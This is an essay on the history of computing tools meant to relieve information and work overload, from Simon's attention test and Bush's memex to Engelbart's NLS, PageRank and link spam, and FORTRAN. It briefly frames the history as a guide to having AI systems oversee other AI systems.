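# Computing tools meant to tame the complexity that computing created: what they delivered and what they suggest for overseeing AI with AI

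## The promise that computers would relieve overload, and how to test it

Information overload occurs when a person receives more material than they can read and judge in the time available. Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, engineers, scientists and managers have repeatedly proposed computers as the cure. They have also proposed them for cases where there is more software to write, more machines to keep running or more administration to do than people can manage. Some of these tools worked very well. Many of them addressed problems that earlier computers had caused, as does the newest proposal, to have artificial intelligence (AI) systems check the work of other AI systems because people cannot keep up with it.

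The usual argument for such tools is that some system has outgrown what people can manage, nobody can shrink it, and so only another machine can run it. *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, a paper from a 1965 computer conference, applied this argument to society as a whole. It said that computing would give every individual "thinking tools", much as industry had given them power tools, and that without such aids an increasingly complex society might not hold together. IBM issued a similar warning about computer systems themselves in 2001. In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, Mowshowitz (1977) described the conventional view that the computer had come just in time to save people from the demands of their own record-keeping institutions. He thought this view was wrong, and he was not the first computer scientist to doubt it.

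Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of programming, saw one version of the promise fail. In the 1950s, machines were too slow and had too little memory, and many programmers expected programming to stop being a problem once better machines arrived. *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture, describes how machines became more than a thousand times as powerful, yet programming grew from a mild problem into a "gigantic" one and the profession landed in a "software crisis". The new machines were harder to handle because other devices could now interrupt a program at unpredictable moments, but Dijkstra thought this was a minor cause. He mainly blamed the machines' greater power, because society's ambition to use them grew in proportion to it and programmers had to build things they would not have dared to attempt a few years earlier.

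None of this means that the faster machines were a bad bargain. People wanted the things that the new programs did. What Dijkstra's account does undermine is the inference from "this machine removes the bottleneck" to "the people at the bottleneck will have less to do". The machines did remove the bottleneck. (Dijkstra went on to sketch a future, due well before 1980, in which programmers would build such systems for a few percent of the labour and almost without bugs. That relief did not arrive on time either.)

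Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT criticized the story that computers had rescued society from overload, and he had worked on one of the rescues himself. He had belonged to the General Electric team that built the first computer system for deposit accounting, for the Bank of America (Computers and People, 1976). *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) parodied the standard essay on the subject. The essayist credits computers with saving the social order from collapse, concedes some dangers, finds a technical fix for each, and ends by calling for more computer research, on the grounds that only computer scientists can protect the world from the fallout of computing.

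Weizenbaum replied more fully in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted that computers had arrived in time, but he thought they had arrived in time "to entrench and stabilize" social and political structures, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. Without computers, he argued, people might have radically renovated those structures or let them totter.

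This is a good objection to the word "only" in "only a machine can manage it". The rescue story compares an institution staffed by clerks with the same institution run by computers, and leaves out the option of changing the institution. A bank or a welfare office that could not keep up might have simplified its rules, split itself into smaller parts or done less. Weizenbaum did not show that any of this would have happened or that it would have been better, and nobody can rerun the 1950s without computers to find out. Depositors in a struggling bank may well have preferred that computers keep it running unchanged.

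Haigh (2003), in *How the Computer Became Information Technology*, argues that promoters of the computer spread the idea of information as a stock of facts for a firm to store and process, which was not how American managers thought of it in 1950. According to Haigh, this idea defined a business problem that the promoters' product could solve. The problem they had in mind was mostly that managers had too few facts to decide well. So some sellers offered the computer as a cure for too little information at about the same time as others offered it as a cure for too much. Both claims could be right in different offices, but a buyer would want some way to find out which applied to theirs.

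### Burdens that computing made and burdens that it inherited

The argument that computers rescue people from overload is strongest where the overload would have existed without computers. Vannevar Bush complained in 1945, when there were hardly any electronic computers, that scientists were publishing more than their colleagues could read. His answer was an imagined desk called the memex, which began the line of linked-retrieval tools that led to the web. Chile's government faced another burden that computing had not created when it took over much of the country's industry in the early 1970s and inherited the factories and their shortages. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed Project Cybersyn, a network of telex machines and a computer, to help manage them.

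Other burdens exist only because computers do. One is writing software, which programming languages and tools are meant to make easier. Another is working out which cabinets, boards and cables make up a working computer, a job Digital Equipment Corporation gave to XCON, an expert system (a program that applies many if-then rules taken from human specialists). A third is configuring, repairing and tuning data centres, which IBM's autonomic computing programme of 2001 was meant to hand to the machines. Weizenbaum's 1972 article compares this kind of work to an island economy whose inhabitants make a living by taking in each other's laundry. The comparison goes too far, because a correctly configured computer goes on to run a payroll or a hospital laboratory, but the hours XCON saved engineers were still spent on work that computing had created.

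In two of the cases, computing created only part of the overload. Firms needed managing long before management information systems, although the stacks of printout on managers' desks were new. Doctors kept notes on paper for generations, but the electronic forms and automatic warnings that now take up part of their day are largely a product of the record systems, and AI note-taking is meant to relieve doctors of work that those systems brought. In the proposal to have AI oversee AI, the overload comes entirely from AI, which produces reports, code and decisions faster than people can review them.

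### Simon's attention test

Herbert Simon, an American student of organisations who later won the Nobel prize in economics, provided the clearest early test of whether a machine relieves anybody's overload. His 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", opens with a pair of rabbits that his neighbours had bought for their daughter. The neighbourhood was soon rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is poor in attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage and its economic corollary, that recipients bear most of the cost of information. Simon used to suggest that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

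This gives a test for any computer or new department. It reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces". *Information and Attention*, an essay on Simon's talk, describes the two ways he thought a system could do that. It can receive and store material that other people would have had to receive, or it can filter and transform its input into output that takes less time to deal with. Designers usually began with the information a system would supply. Simon thought this was backwards, and that what mattered most was how much information the system would allow to be withheld.

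His example of getting it wrong was a Foreign Office whose teletypes, which printed incoming dispatches, fell behind whenever world events were busy. The office replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. In the story, as quoted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018), nobody seems to have asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could cope with the larger volume. The new printers kept up as intended, but the backlog moved to the people who had to read the dispatches.

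The words "previously received by others" are easy to overlook but important. If a system digests a million sensor readings a day and prints a ten-page summary, but nobody ever read the sensor readings, it saves no attention and gives somebody ten more pages to read, even though the reduction in volume looks like an enormous saving.

Two scholars who discussed the talk with Simon in the same session raised difficulties that he had passed over. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, pointed out that attention is a series of operations in which a person has to recognise what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. A summary shortens the reading but may not shorten the deciding or the acting. Deutsch also wanted some redundancy, so that one filter could not remove a relevant fact from the whole organisation, but redundancy requires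 more attention. The economist Martin Shubik observed that the best system is not necessarily the one that processes the most data, and that full financial accounts are an effective way to swindle shareholders who cannot understand the footnotes.

Simon held to the main point for the rest of his life. In *Organizing and coordinating talk and silence in organizations*, Simon (2002) still called for severe selectivity and for communication that would "inform and not bury the recipients".

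### The load arithmetic

Simon's test compares what goes into a system with what comes out. It does not allow for the amount going in to change because the system exists, which is what happened to Dijkstra's programmers, and it leaves out the labour of keeping the system going. Both are easy to add:

load = (number of items × minutes per item) + upkeep

Upkeep is the continuing human work of correcting and updating a tool as its surroundings change. Suppose an office handles 100 items a week at 10 minutes each, or 1,000 minutes in total. It buys a tool that cuts the handling time to 2 minutes per item. Because items now take so little effort to produce and process, people start sending 700 a week.

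| Situation | Items | Minutes per item | Load before upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tool, same volume | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Tool, higher volume | 700 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Higher volume, tool withdrawn | 700 | 10 | 7,000 |

The 600 extra items are induced volume, meaning items that appear because a tool has made them easier to produce or process. Staff can truthfully report that the tool saves eight minutes on every item, even though the office now works 40 percent longer than before, not counting upkeep. The tool reduces total working time only if the office handles fewer than 500 items a week, or fewer than 400 if upkeep takes 200 minutes a week.

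Net relief is the human work that a tool removes, minus the work of running, checking and maintaining it. Handling the induced items counts as part of running the tool, so net relief here is minus 400 minutes before subtracting maintenance. A trial that times a few users on a fixed set of items would show an 80 percent saving, but it would leave out the induced items and the maintenance.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the tool induced all 600 extra items. If 300 of them would have come anyway, because the town grew or the law changed, the office without its tool would have faced 400 items and 4,000 minutes of work, and the tool has saved it 2,600 minutes. The timesheets are identical in both cases, but the verdict reverses. Whether computing caused the extra work therefore affects the calculation as well as the credit. A rising workload is fairly good evidence against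 the tool if the tool or its predecessors fed the growth, but poor evidence if the growth plainly came from outside. For most historical cases, nobody recorded enough to separate the two causes cleanly, so any verdict on net relief has to be approximate.

A tool can be a good purchase even if its net relief is negative. The office handles seven times as many items for 1.4 times the work, which may be an excellent use of 400 minutes if the extra items are replies to people who used to get none. Simon's friends were alarmed by the true cost of their newspaper but did not cancel it. However, buyers have often paid for tools that were promised to take work off the staff and instead let the office do much more.

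### Three questions to put to every tool

Did the tool do its task? Did total human work fall? Could people still check the tool, or withdraw from it?

The question about the task is the narrowest, and engineers usually have records that answer it. For XCON, the question is whether it listed the right cables.

The load arithmetic addresses the question about total work, and the total has to include work done by people outside the office that bought the tool. Mowshowitz made this point about factories. A firm that merges scattered plants into one large one counts the savings on its own books, while society at large bears much of the cost of transport, waste and security. Information tools shift work in the same way. A program that lets one administrator send a form to 300 colleagues in a minute saves the administrator an afternoon, but if the form takes each colleague five minutes, together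 they spend 25 hours on it.

A tool can do its task and cut total work yet leave nobody able to tell when it has gone wrong, so whether people can check it is a separate question. Weizenbaum's 1972 article contrasted Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics, with many of the programs that managers and generals relied on. Mathlab rested on explicit theory, so a user who doubted a result could, program errors aside, dispute the mathematics. The other programs were patchworks of techniques that somebody had strung together until they worked, with no underlying theory to dispute. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) wrote that people who use the output of a large and complex system can either redo the computer's work or accept its output uncritically.

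Rosenberg's dilemma is severe when measured in minutes. If checking an item means redoing it, each item takes the original 10 minutes plus 2 minutes of handling, and the office would be better off without the tool. The dilemma leaves out the option of checking a sample. Redoing one item in ten adds an average of one minute per item and brings the load to 2,100 minutes a week. Sampling finds common errors quickly but is much worse at finding a rare and expensive one. It also needs somebody who can still do the work by hand, a skill people may lose once they stop using it. It also matters who does the checking. Rosenberg's example is an airline reservation system that is perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the analysts who have to modify it.

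The last line of the table shows what would happen if the tool were withdrawn. Before the office had the tool, it could do all its work by hand in 1,000 minutes. At the new volume, that would take 7,000 minutes, and the staff now has only 1,400 minutes a week, enough for 140 of the 700 items. This is dependence, which means that people can no longer do the work at its present scale without the tool. It can develop even if the tool works perfectly and nobody decides to become dependent on it.

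## Linking and searching the record: the memex, Engelbart and the web

Vannevar Bush coordinated the work of about six thousand American scientists during the Second World War. In July 1945 he proposed a peacetime task for them. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) argued that researchers were publishing far more than their colleagues could use, and were still searching the literature with methods from the age of square-rigged ships. By his account, the world lost Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics for a generation because Mendel's paper did not reach the few people able to understand and extend it.

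Bush thought the problem was selection rather than scientists writing too much. By selection he meant finding the item that matters at the moment in a large store. A personnel officer could already drop a few thousand punched cards into a sorter and get a list of every employee who lived in Trenton and knew Spanish. But the sorter examined every card in turn, at a few hundred a minute, which was much too slow for matching one set of fingerprints against five million.

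Bush had worked on a faster sorter himself, the rapid selector, which his group at MIT prototyped in the late 1930s. It ran a reel of microfilm past photocells. Each frame held a document in miniature beside a pattern of dots that encoded its subject. When the dots matched the code the operator had set, a flash lamp copied the frame onto a second film while the reel kept moving. *Emanuel Goldberg, Electronic Document Retrieval, and Vannevar Bush's Memex* (Buckland, 1992) showed that Goldberg had demonstrated a machine on the same principle in Germany by 1931. Bush's selector could find every document under a subject code that somebody had already assigned, but it could not lead a reader from one document to a related one.

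### The memex

Bush wanted that second ability most. A conventional index puts each item in one place, and a reader who has found one item must leave the index and start again to find the next. He argued that people think by association, so a machine should let them store associations.

His imagined machine, the memex, was a desk with slanting translucent screens on top, a keyboard, and buttons and levers. One end of the desk held the owner's books, journals, letters and notes on microfilm. The owner would buy most of this material already filmed, and could add handwritten notes by laying them on a glass plate and pressing a lever to photograph them. Tapping a book's code on the keyboard projected its title page. Pushing another lever to the right turned the pages one by one, and pushing it further turned them ten or a hundred at a time.

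Bush considered all of this conventional. The new part was a way of tying two items together. The owner named a new trail, entered the name in a code book and projected the two items side by side. Each item had blank code spaces along the bottom, with a pointer marking one of them. When the owner pressed a key, the memex wrote the trail's code word in both marked spaces and added dots, readable by photocell, that gave the index number of the other item. After that, whenever either item was on a screen, pressing a button below the code space brought up the other. An owner who joined many items could page through them as if they were a new book, and any item could belong to several trails.

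Bush's example is a memex owner who wants to know why the short Turkish bow seems to have beaten the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He finds a sketchy encyclopedia article and a relevant passage in a history, ties them together, and adds more items and some comments. When the elasticity of the materials turns out to matter, he starts a side trail through physics textbooks and tables of constants, and inserts a page of his own analysis. Several years later, a friend brings up how people resist useful innovations. The owner remembers that the Europeans did not adopt the Turkish bow even though it outranged them, and calls up the trail in a few keystrokes. He photographs it and gives the copy to the friend to put in another memex.

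With a trail like this, the friend doesn't have to search for the records but still has to read them. Somebody also has to build the trail, and Bush expected a new profession of "trail blazers" who would enjoy doing so. He explained that Leibniz's seventeenth-century calculator failed because it required more labour than it saved, but he made no such estimate for the memex. Much of his article describes devices for producing more records, including a walnut-sized camera worn on a scientist's forehead and a machine that types what it hears. After describing them, Bush conceded that "thus far we seem to be worse off than before", since people could extend the record enormously but could hardly consult it at its present size.

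Nobody built a memex, and digital computers overtook microfilm. Lesk's *The Seven Ages of Information Retrieval* compared Bush's forecasts with what existed in the mid-1990s. All the photographic inventions Bush forecast existed by then, but they had mattered less than he expected. Bush had also wanted a store to which its owner could add 5,000 pages a day for hundreds of years. Lesk estimated that this would take about 7.5 terabytes, while his own laboratory had roughly 2 gigabytes per person. Lesk thought Bush was further off about what the systems would be used for. Bush started with the scientist's own notes and associations, but the industry built uniform tools for searching published literature, so most people could search a library better than their own files.

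### Engelbart's system of people and tools

Douglas Engelbart, a young US Navy radar technician, found the article in a Red Cross library on the Philippine island of Leyte in the autumn of 1945. He told Bush this in Engelbart (1962), *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, and asked for permission to quote the article at length. By then he was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, finishing a report for the US Air Force.

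*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) rests on the claim that population and production were growing quickly, but the complexity of humanity's problems and the urgency of solving them were growing even faster. Engelbart concluded that people needed better ways to deal with complexity. He offered no measure of complexity, so the claim is hard to test. It is plausible for some problems but doubtful for others, such as supplying a city with clean water, where engineers had largely caught up.

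Engelbart's remedy was broader than Bush's. People solve problems with physical tools, a language of concepts and symbols, working methods, and training in all three. Engelbart argued that designers should improve the person and these aids together, as one system. He called this system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

The report illustrates the point with an imaginary typewriter with a reading stylus. When a writer sweeps the stylus over a line of an old draft, the machine types a copy of it. At first this only saves retyping. But once rearranging text is easy, the writer can write down thoughts in any order and sort them later, keep more complicated files, and take on more complicated arguments. Engelbart thought the main benefit was that improving one basic step changes how a person does all the work that depends on it. It also means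 that the writer may work just as long as before on something harder, which is roughly what Dijkstra later said had happened to programmers.

Engelbart had no better writing tool to test, so he and his colleagues tested a worse one, a pencil tied to a brick. A short sentence about augmentation took 7 seconds to type, 20 to write by hand and 65 to write at normal size with the brick. Large, sprawling letters cut the brick's time to 42 seconds but spilled onto a second sheet. He supposed that if the brick had been the only kind of pencil, record keeping in commerce and government would probably have taken a very different form, and society would have developed differently. The effort of writing out calculations and long arguments would also have discouraged people from experimenting with new concepts and lowered their useful output. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) quotes his later explanation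 that we can write as fast as we do only because of an accident of the size of our bodies and tools, and that books and academic work would be very different if writing were slow.

The timings show only that a heavy pencil slows people down. The idea that this would change thought and language is a thought experiment, for which Engelbart claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation". It also suggests something he did not pursue, that if slow writing would have lowered people's output, faster writing tools raise it and leave readers with more to read.

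### Bootstrapping, and why only the mouse spread

Engelbart's research plan was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to speed up later work. He proposed starting with computer programmers, because his own group would be writing programs and could use better programming tools to build further tools. He called this bootstrapping, a term also used in proposals to have AI systems help check their successors.

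The group, which became the Augmentation Research Center at SRI, followed the plan closely. It built NLS, the "oNLine System", with money from NASA and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. NLS had linked documents, several windows on a screen, electronic mail and shared editing. Its programmers wrote and maintained NLS inside NLS, linking the source code to design documents, bug reports and change requests. They also kept a permanent journal of notes and discussions that anyone in the group could link to. Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, reports that the journal's catalogue had reached 30,000 entries five years after the centre joined the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

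In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system at a computer conference in San Francisco, working from the stage over a connection to the laboratory about thirty miles away. He collapsed a document to its headings and expanded it again, followed links, and edited text with a colleague whose face appeared on the screen. The audience was excited, but the commercial computer industry thought the approach impractical. The equipment was expensive to maintain, and keeping the display generators running took one and a half people full time.

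The mouse came out of a side project, a comparison of pointing devices that NASA paid for. Engelbart sketched a mouse, and his colleague Bill English built it and entered it. It beat the light pen and the joystick at placing a cursor on the screen. The centre also used a five-key keyset, which let one hand type commands while the other moved the mouse. Engelbart estimated that people could learn to use the two together in under five hours, but the keyset never caught on outside the group.

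The methods fared worse than either device. Barnes describes a staff under strain. The system changed every six to eight months, and the people building it were also the subjects of the experiment, so they had to keep learning new roles and new ways of working together. The centre brought in psychologists to observe and help, and they noticed that people who had resisted learning a system became just as unwilling to give it up once they knew it. Some researchers left for Xerox PARC, a new laboratory nearby, which used many of the centre's ideas in its work on personal computers. After ARPA stopped funding the centre, the staff shrank from about 35 to a dozen, and finally to Engelbart alone.

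*A Lifetime Pursuit*, by Engelbart's daughter and business partner Christina Engelbart, puts more of the blame on NLS's buyers. The computer services company Tymshare took over NLS and the remaining staff in 1977 and 1978. (She gives the peak staff as 47, including the people who ran an information service for the Arpanet.) She writes that Tymshare wanted a product to sell, so it dropped the work on human methods and disbanded the user group her father had built up. Tymshare's version ran on large computers, and it lost customers when personal computers spread in the 1980s.

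These accounts are broadly compatible, and neither shows that the methods were bad. A firm could put a mouse on one desk without changing anything else, but to adopt Engelbart's methods, a whole team had to change its tools, vocabulary, habits and training together, and then do so again six months later. The methods were also harder to test. English could test a mouse against a joystick in an afternoon, but a fair test of the complete system would need two comparable teams and several years. Engelbart never thought the devices were the main thing. Looking back on thirty years in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, he named his framework, rather than any technology, as the source of whatever was unique in the work.

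### From hand-made trails to ranked links

While Engelbart worked on links, librarians and engineers worked on search, and they ran into induced volume early. Computers made printed indexes easy to search, so publishers no longer had to limit each document to a few index terms. Indexing became more detailed and, Lesk notes, promptly became too expensive to do properly. The solution was to drop the human indexers and search the full text of the documents.

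To find out whether this worked, Cyril Cleverdon, at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, developed two measures that engineers still use. Recall is the fraction of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the fraction of the documents found that are relevant. Returning more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision. In the experiments of the 1960s, searching free text did about as well as searching the indexers' terms, and it cost far less. But the largest test collection held only 1,400 abstracts. On the web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed at the physics laboratory CERN in 1989, a search for a common word could match hundreds of thousands of pages, and readers would not look past the first few dozen.

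Anyone could put a link on a web page, and it worked for every reader, whereas a memex trail worked only for its owner and for friends with a copy. But web links had no names and were not part of a trail. People first tried to organise the web by hand, in directories such as Yahoo's, but the web grew too large for them.

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, used the links in a different way. Their search engine, Google, treated each link as a small recommendation, as Brin and Page (1998) describe in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. A recommendation counts for more if it comes from a page that many others recommend, and for less if the recommending page hands out many. In the version where all the scores add up to 1, the PageRank of a page p is

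PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + PR(q₂)/L(q₂) + …]

Here N is the number of pages, q₁, q₂ and so on are the pages that link to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The constant d is usually 0.85. The formula can be read as describing a reader who follows a random link 85 percent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it.

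Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With N = 3, every page gets a base of 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the formula gives

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution is A = 0.388, B = 0.215 and C = 0.397. C ranks first because it has two incoming links. A has only one, but it comes from C, which gives A its whole vote, so A scores almost as high. B gets only half of A's vote. On the real web, a computer starts every page with the same score and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

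Google saved a great deal of labour by collecting the judgements in links that millions of people had already made for their own reasons, so nobody had to become one of Bush's trail blazers. But it discarded the order of the items in a trail and the owner's comments on why they belonged together, which were the parts Bush cared about.

It also gave people a reason to make links that weren't recommendations. Suppose B's owner creates seven empty pages that each link to B, and replaces B's link to C with links to those seven pages. There are now ten pages, so the base score falls to 0.015.

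| Page | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.043 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.033 |
| Each of the seven new pages | – | 0.069 |

B now scores ten times as much as A, although A and C have not changed. Each new page has its own base score and passes most of it to B, and because B links only to the new pages, most of the score it passes on comes back to it. Seven new pages would achieve nothing on a web of billions, but a program can generate a million. Spammers built such "link farms", posted links in the comments on other people's blogs, and bought links from respectable sites.

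Page, Brin and two colleagues had considered manipulation in an early technical report, *The PageRank Citation Ranking*. They thought the worst case was people buying links on important sites, and expected the cost to keep that under control, but it did not. The New York Times's *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011) reported that the department store J. C. Penney had topped results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, helped by paid links on many unrelated sites. The company denied arranging the links, and Google's staff demoted it by hand.

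The defences also needed people. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed starting with a small set of sites that a human expert had inspected and spreading trust from them along their links. Google and other search engines also began to ignore links that a site had marked as unendorsed, and added many other signals to the ranking. PageRank replaced the trail blazers' work but created a permanent contest with spammers, which required a lot of upkeep.

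### Finding papers and keeping up with them

Linked retrieval fulfilled Bush's hopes for finding known items. He worried about a scholar who searched diligently but could reach only one useful item a week. Someone who remembers part of a title can now usually open the paper within a minute. Some of this relief came early. In the 1970s the publishers of *Chemical Abstracts* feared that merging their yearly indexes into a five-year index by hand would take more than five years, and Lesk records that computers solved the problem.

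A reader can also partly check this kind of search. Opening a result shows whether it is the right paper, so poor precision is obvious. But a reader has no way to notice poor recall, such as when the engine ranks a relevant paper on page forty. Mendel's paper could be overlooked this way today, even with a working link to it.

The evidence on keeping up with a field is much less encouraging. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth Rates of Modern Science*, estimate that the scientific literature has grown by about 4 percent a year over the long run, doubling roughly every 17 years. Lately it has grown faster. Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *The Strain on Scientific Publishing*, found that the main databases indexed about 47 percent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists grew much more slowly.

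Carol Tenopir, Donald King and their colleagues have surveyed the reading of American academics since 1977. Scientists reported reading about 150 articles a year in 1977 and about 264 in 2012, slightly fewer than in the previous survey. The time they spent on each article fell from just under 50 minutes to just over 30, so their total reading time rose only from about 120 hours a year to about 140. At 4 percent annual growth, the literature roughly quadrupled over the same 35 years. Search and electronic journals apparently helped people read more articles, mostly by reading each one faster. These figures are people's own estimates, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

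Nobody needed to read the whole literature, and a scientist can keep up by choosing a narrower field. Bush counted this specialization as part of the problem because it left people with only a superficial grasp of neighbouring fields.

A rising number of papers may also make it harder for new ideas to get noticed. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that as a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published about 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on the works everyone knows, so even a good new paper has trouble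 getting attention. But citations are an imperfect record of attention. Researchers cite famous papers out of habit, and those in a large field may agree more about its foundations.

Researchers still dispute whether search tools narrow what scientists cite. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, found that as more journal issues went online, authors cited newer work and fewer distinct articles. He suspected that browsing through print had exposed researchers to material that an efficient search skips. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009), in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007*, measured the spread of citations over a century and found that it had widened. The two studies use different measures, but the second makes it harder to blame search, since citations may not have narrowed at all.

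AI has since made papers easier to produce. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) analysed about two million preprints from three repositories and used traces in the abstracts to detect when an author had started writing with a language model. After they started, these authors posted about a third more papers on one repository and over half more on the other two. The gains were largest for researchers who were probably not native English speakers, which is a benefit to people the old system disadvantaged. The study also found that readers who used an AI-assisted search engine reached newer and less-cited work than those who used conventional search.

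Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted work as a whole covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and scientists who built on the same AI-assisted work engaged with each other 22 percent less. This is probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws researchers towards established problems. Some of the gap in output surely reflects who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists with large laboratories would publish more in any case. The narrowing is harder to explain that way. It does not contradict the finding about AI search, because readers can discover more varied papers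 while researchers converge on fewer topics.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI had made writing style less useful to reviewers and readers for filtering papers. Before language models, polished and complex prose was a weak sign of careful work. Among manuscripts written with AI help, more complex prose was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal. A reviewer who used to set aside badly written papers after a page now has to read further into each paper to judge it, and there are more papers to read.

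## Programming languages and tools for writing software

In 1962, Engelbart proposed beginning with programmers because they could use better tools to build more tools. They had already had one excellent tool, IBM's FORTRAN, for five years. It let them write programs in something close to ordinary algebra. It came with a compiler, a program that translates such a language into the simple instructions a computer can carry out.

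Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote the computer's instructions themselves, either as numbers or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. John Backus (1981) recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that a computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that debugging, or finding mistakes in programs, took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the centre's budget, and the share would grow as computers got cheaper. This was one of his main reasons for proposing the FORTRAN project to his boss at IBM in late 1953.

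Most programmers doubted that FORTRAN could work. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, and some promoters had credited theirs with almost human abilities to understand what the user wanted. Backus wrote that, on closer inspection, these systems often did clerical tasks, inefficiently and with many exceptions. His team believed that if FORTRAN's programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, programmers might well reject it.

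### From a formula to machine instructions

Take the FORTRAN statement

X = A + B**2 * (E + F)

where one asterisk means "times" and two mean "to the power of". The computer cannot do this in one step, so the compiler has to find an order of steps that gives the right answer. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, described the method with a nearly identical formula. The compiler scanned the line once and gave every operation a level, following the rules of algebra: powers come before multiplication, multiplication before addition, and anything in brackets before what surrounds it. It then split the formula into small pieces with names of their own. Here those are u1 = E + F, u2 = B**2, u3 = u2 * u1, and finally X = A + u3.

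IBM's 704 computer did its arithmetic in a register called the accumulator, and took one of the two numbers in a multiplication from a second register. A straightforward translation for the 704 has ten instructions. With A = 5, B = 3, E = 1 and F = 4, they work like this:

| Instruction | What it does | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CLA E | Fetch E | 1 |
| FAD F | Add F | 5 |
| STO T1 | Save a copy as T1 | 5 |
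| LDQ B | Put B in the second register | 5 |
| FMP B | Multiply the second register by B | 9 |
| STO T2 | Save a copy as T2 | 9 |
| LDQ T2 | Put T2 in the second register | 9 |
| FMP T1 | Multiply the second register by T1 | 45 |
| FAD A | Add A | 50 |
| STO X | Save the answer as X | 50 |

After the second multiplication, 45 is already in the accumulator, where the machine needs it to add A. The compiler checked for such cases and left out the instructions that would have saved the number and fetched it again. It also computed B**2 as a multiplication, because the general routine for powers took longer.

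Loops were much harder to translate well. The 704 had only three index registers for stepping through lists of numbers, and a program that kept swapping their contents would be slow. So one part of the compiler simulated the program, using random numbers to choose a direction at each branch, and counted how often each stretch of code ran. Another part moved as much of the swapping as it could to the stretches that ran least often. Backus remembered that the results often astonished the people who had built the compiler.

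### What IBM promised and what users measured

In a preliminary report, IBM (1954) estimated how much FORTRAN would save. Of every dollar spent on solving a typical problem, less than 25 cents went on analysis and planning, more than 25 cents on paying people to code and debug, about 25 cents on machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents on running the finished program. Since FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", IBM expected the cost to fall by more than half and each machine's useful output to almost double. It also said that FORTRAN programs would run about as fast as hand-coded ones, a claim that Backus later admitted was based more on faith than on knowledge.

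The promise about debugging was too strong, apparently because programmers could still make mistakes in writing their formulas. The same report advised them to check a complicated formula for missing brackets by numbering the brackets by hand, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket.

The promises about effort and speed held up well. Backus and colleagues described a programmer who took a one-day course and then programmed a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The computer took six minutes to translate them into about 1,000 instructions. The first output was wrong because of a mistake in one of his statements, which he found and fixed. He thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The team warned that a single example chosen by a system's makers, as this one was, is seldom a good measure.

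*Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) later gave better figures, from the cost records of the Service Bureau Corporation, which did a lot of programming under contract. Each working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language, and users found that the programs ran at about the same speed. According to Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, General Motors made its own measurements and found that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding by a factor of between 5 and 10, and the overall cost, including computer time, by a factor of 2½.

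The compiler took about 18 person-years to build. By 1958 some sixty computer centres could use it, so the work came to less than four person-months per centre. Few of the tools proposed to relieve overload have such a good record.

### Why the compiler worked so well

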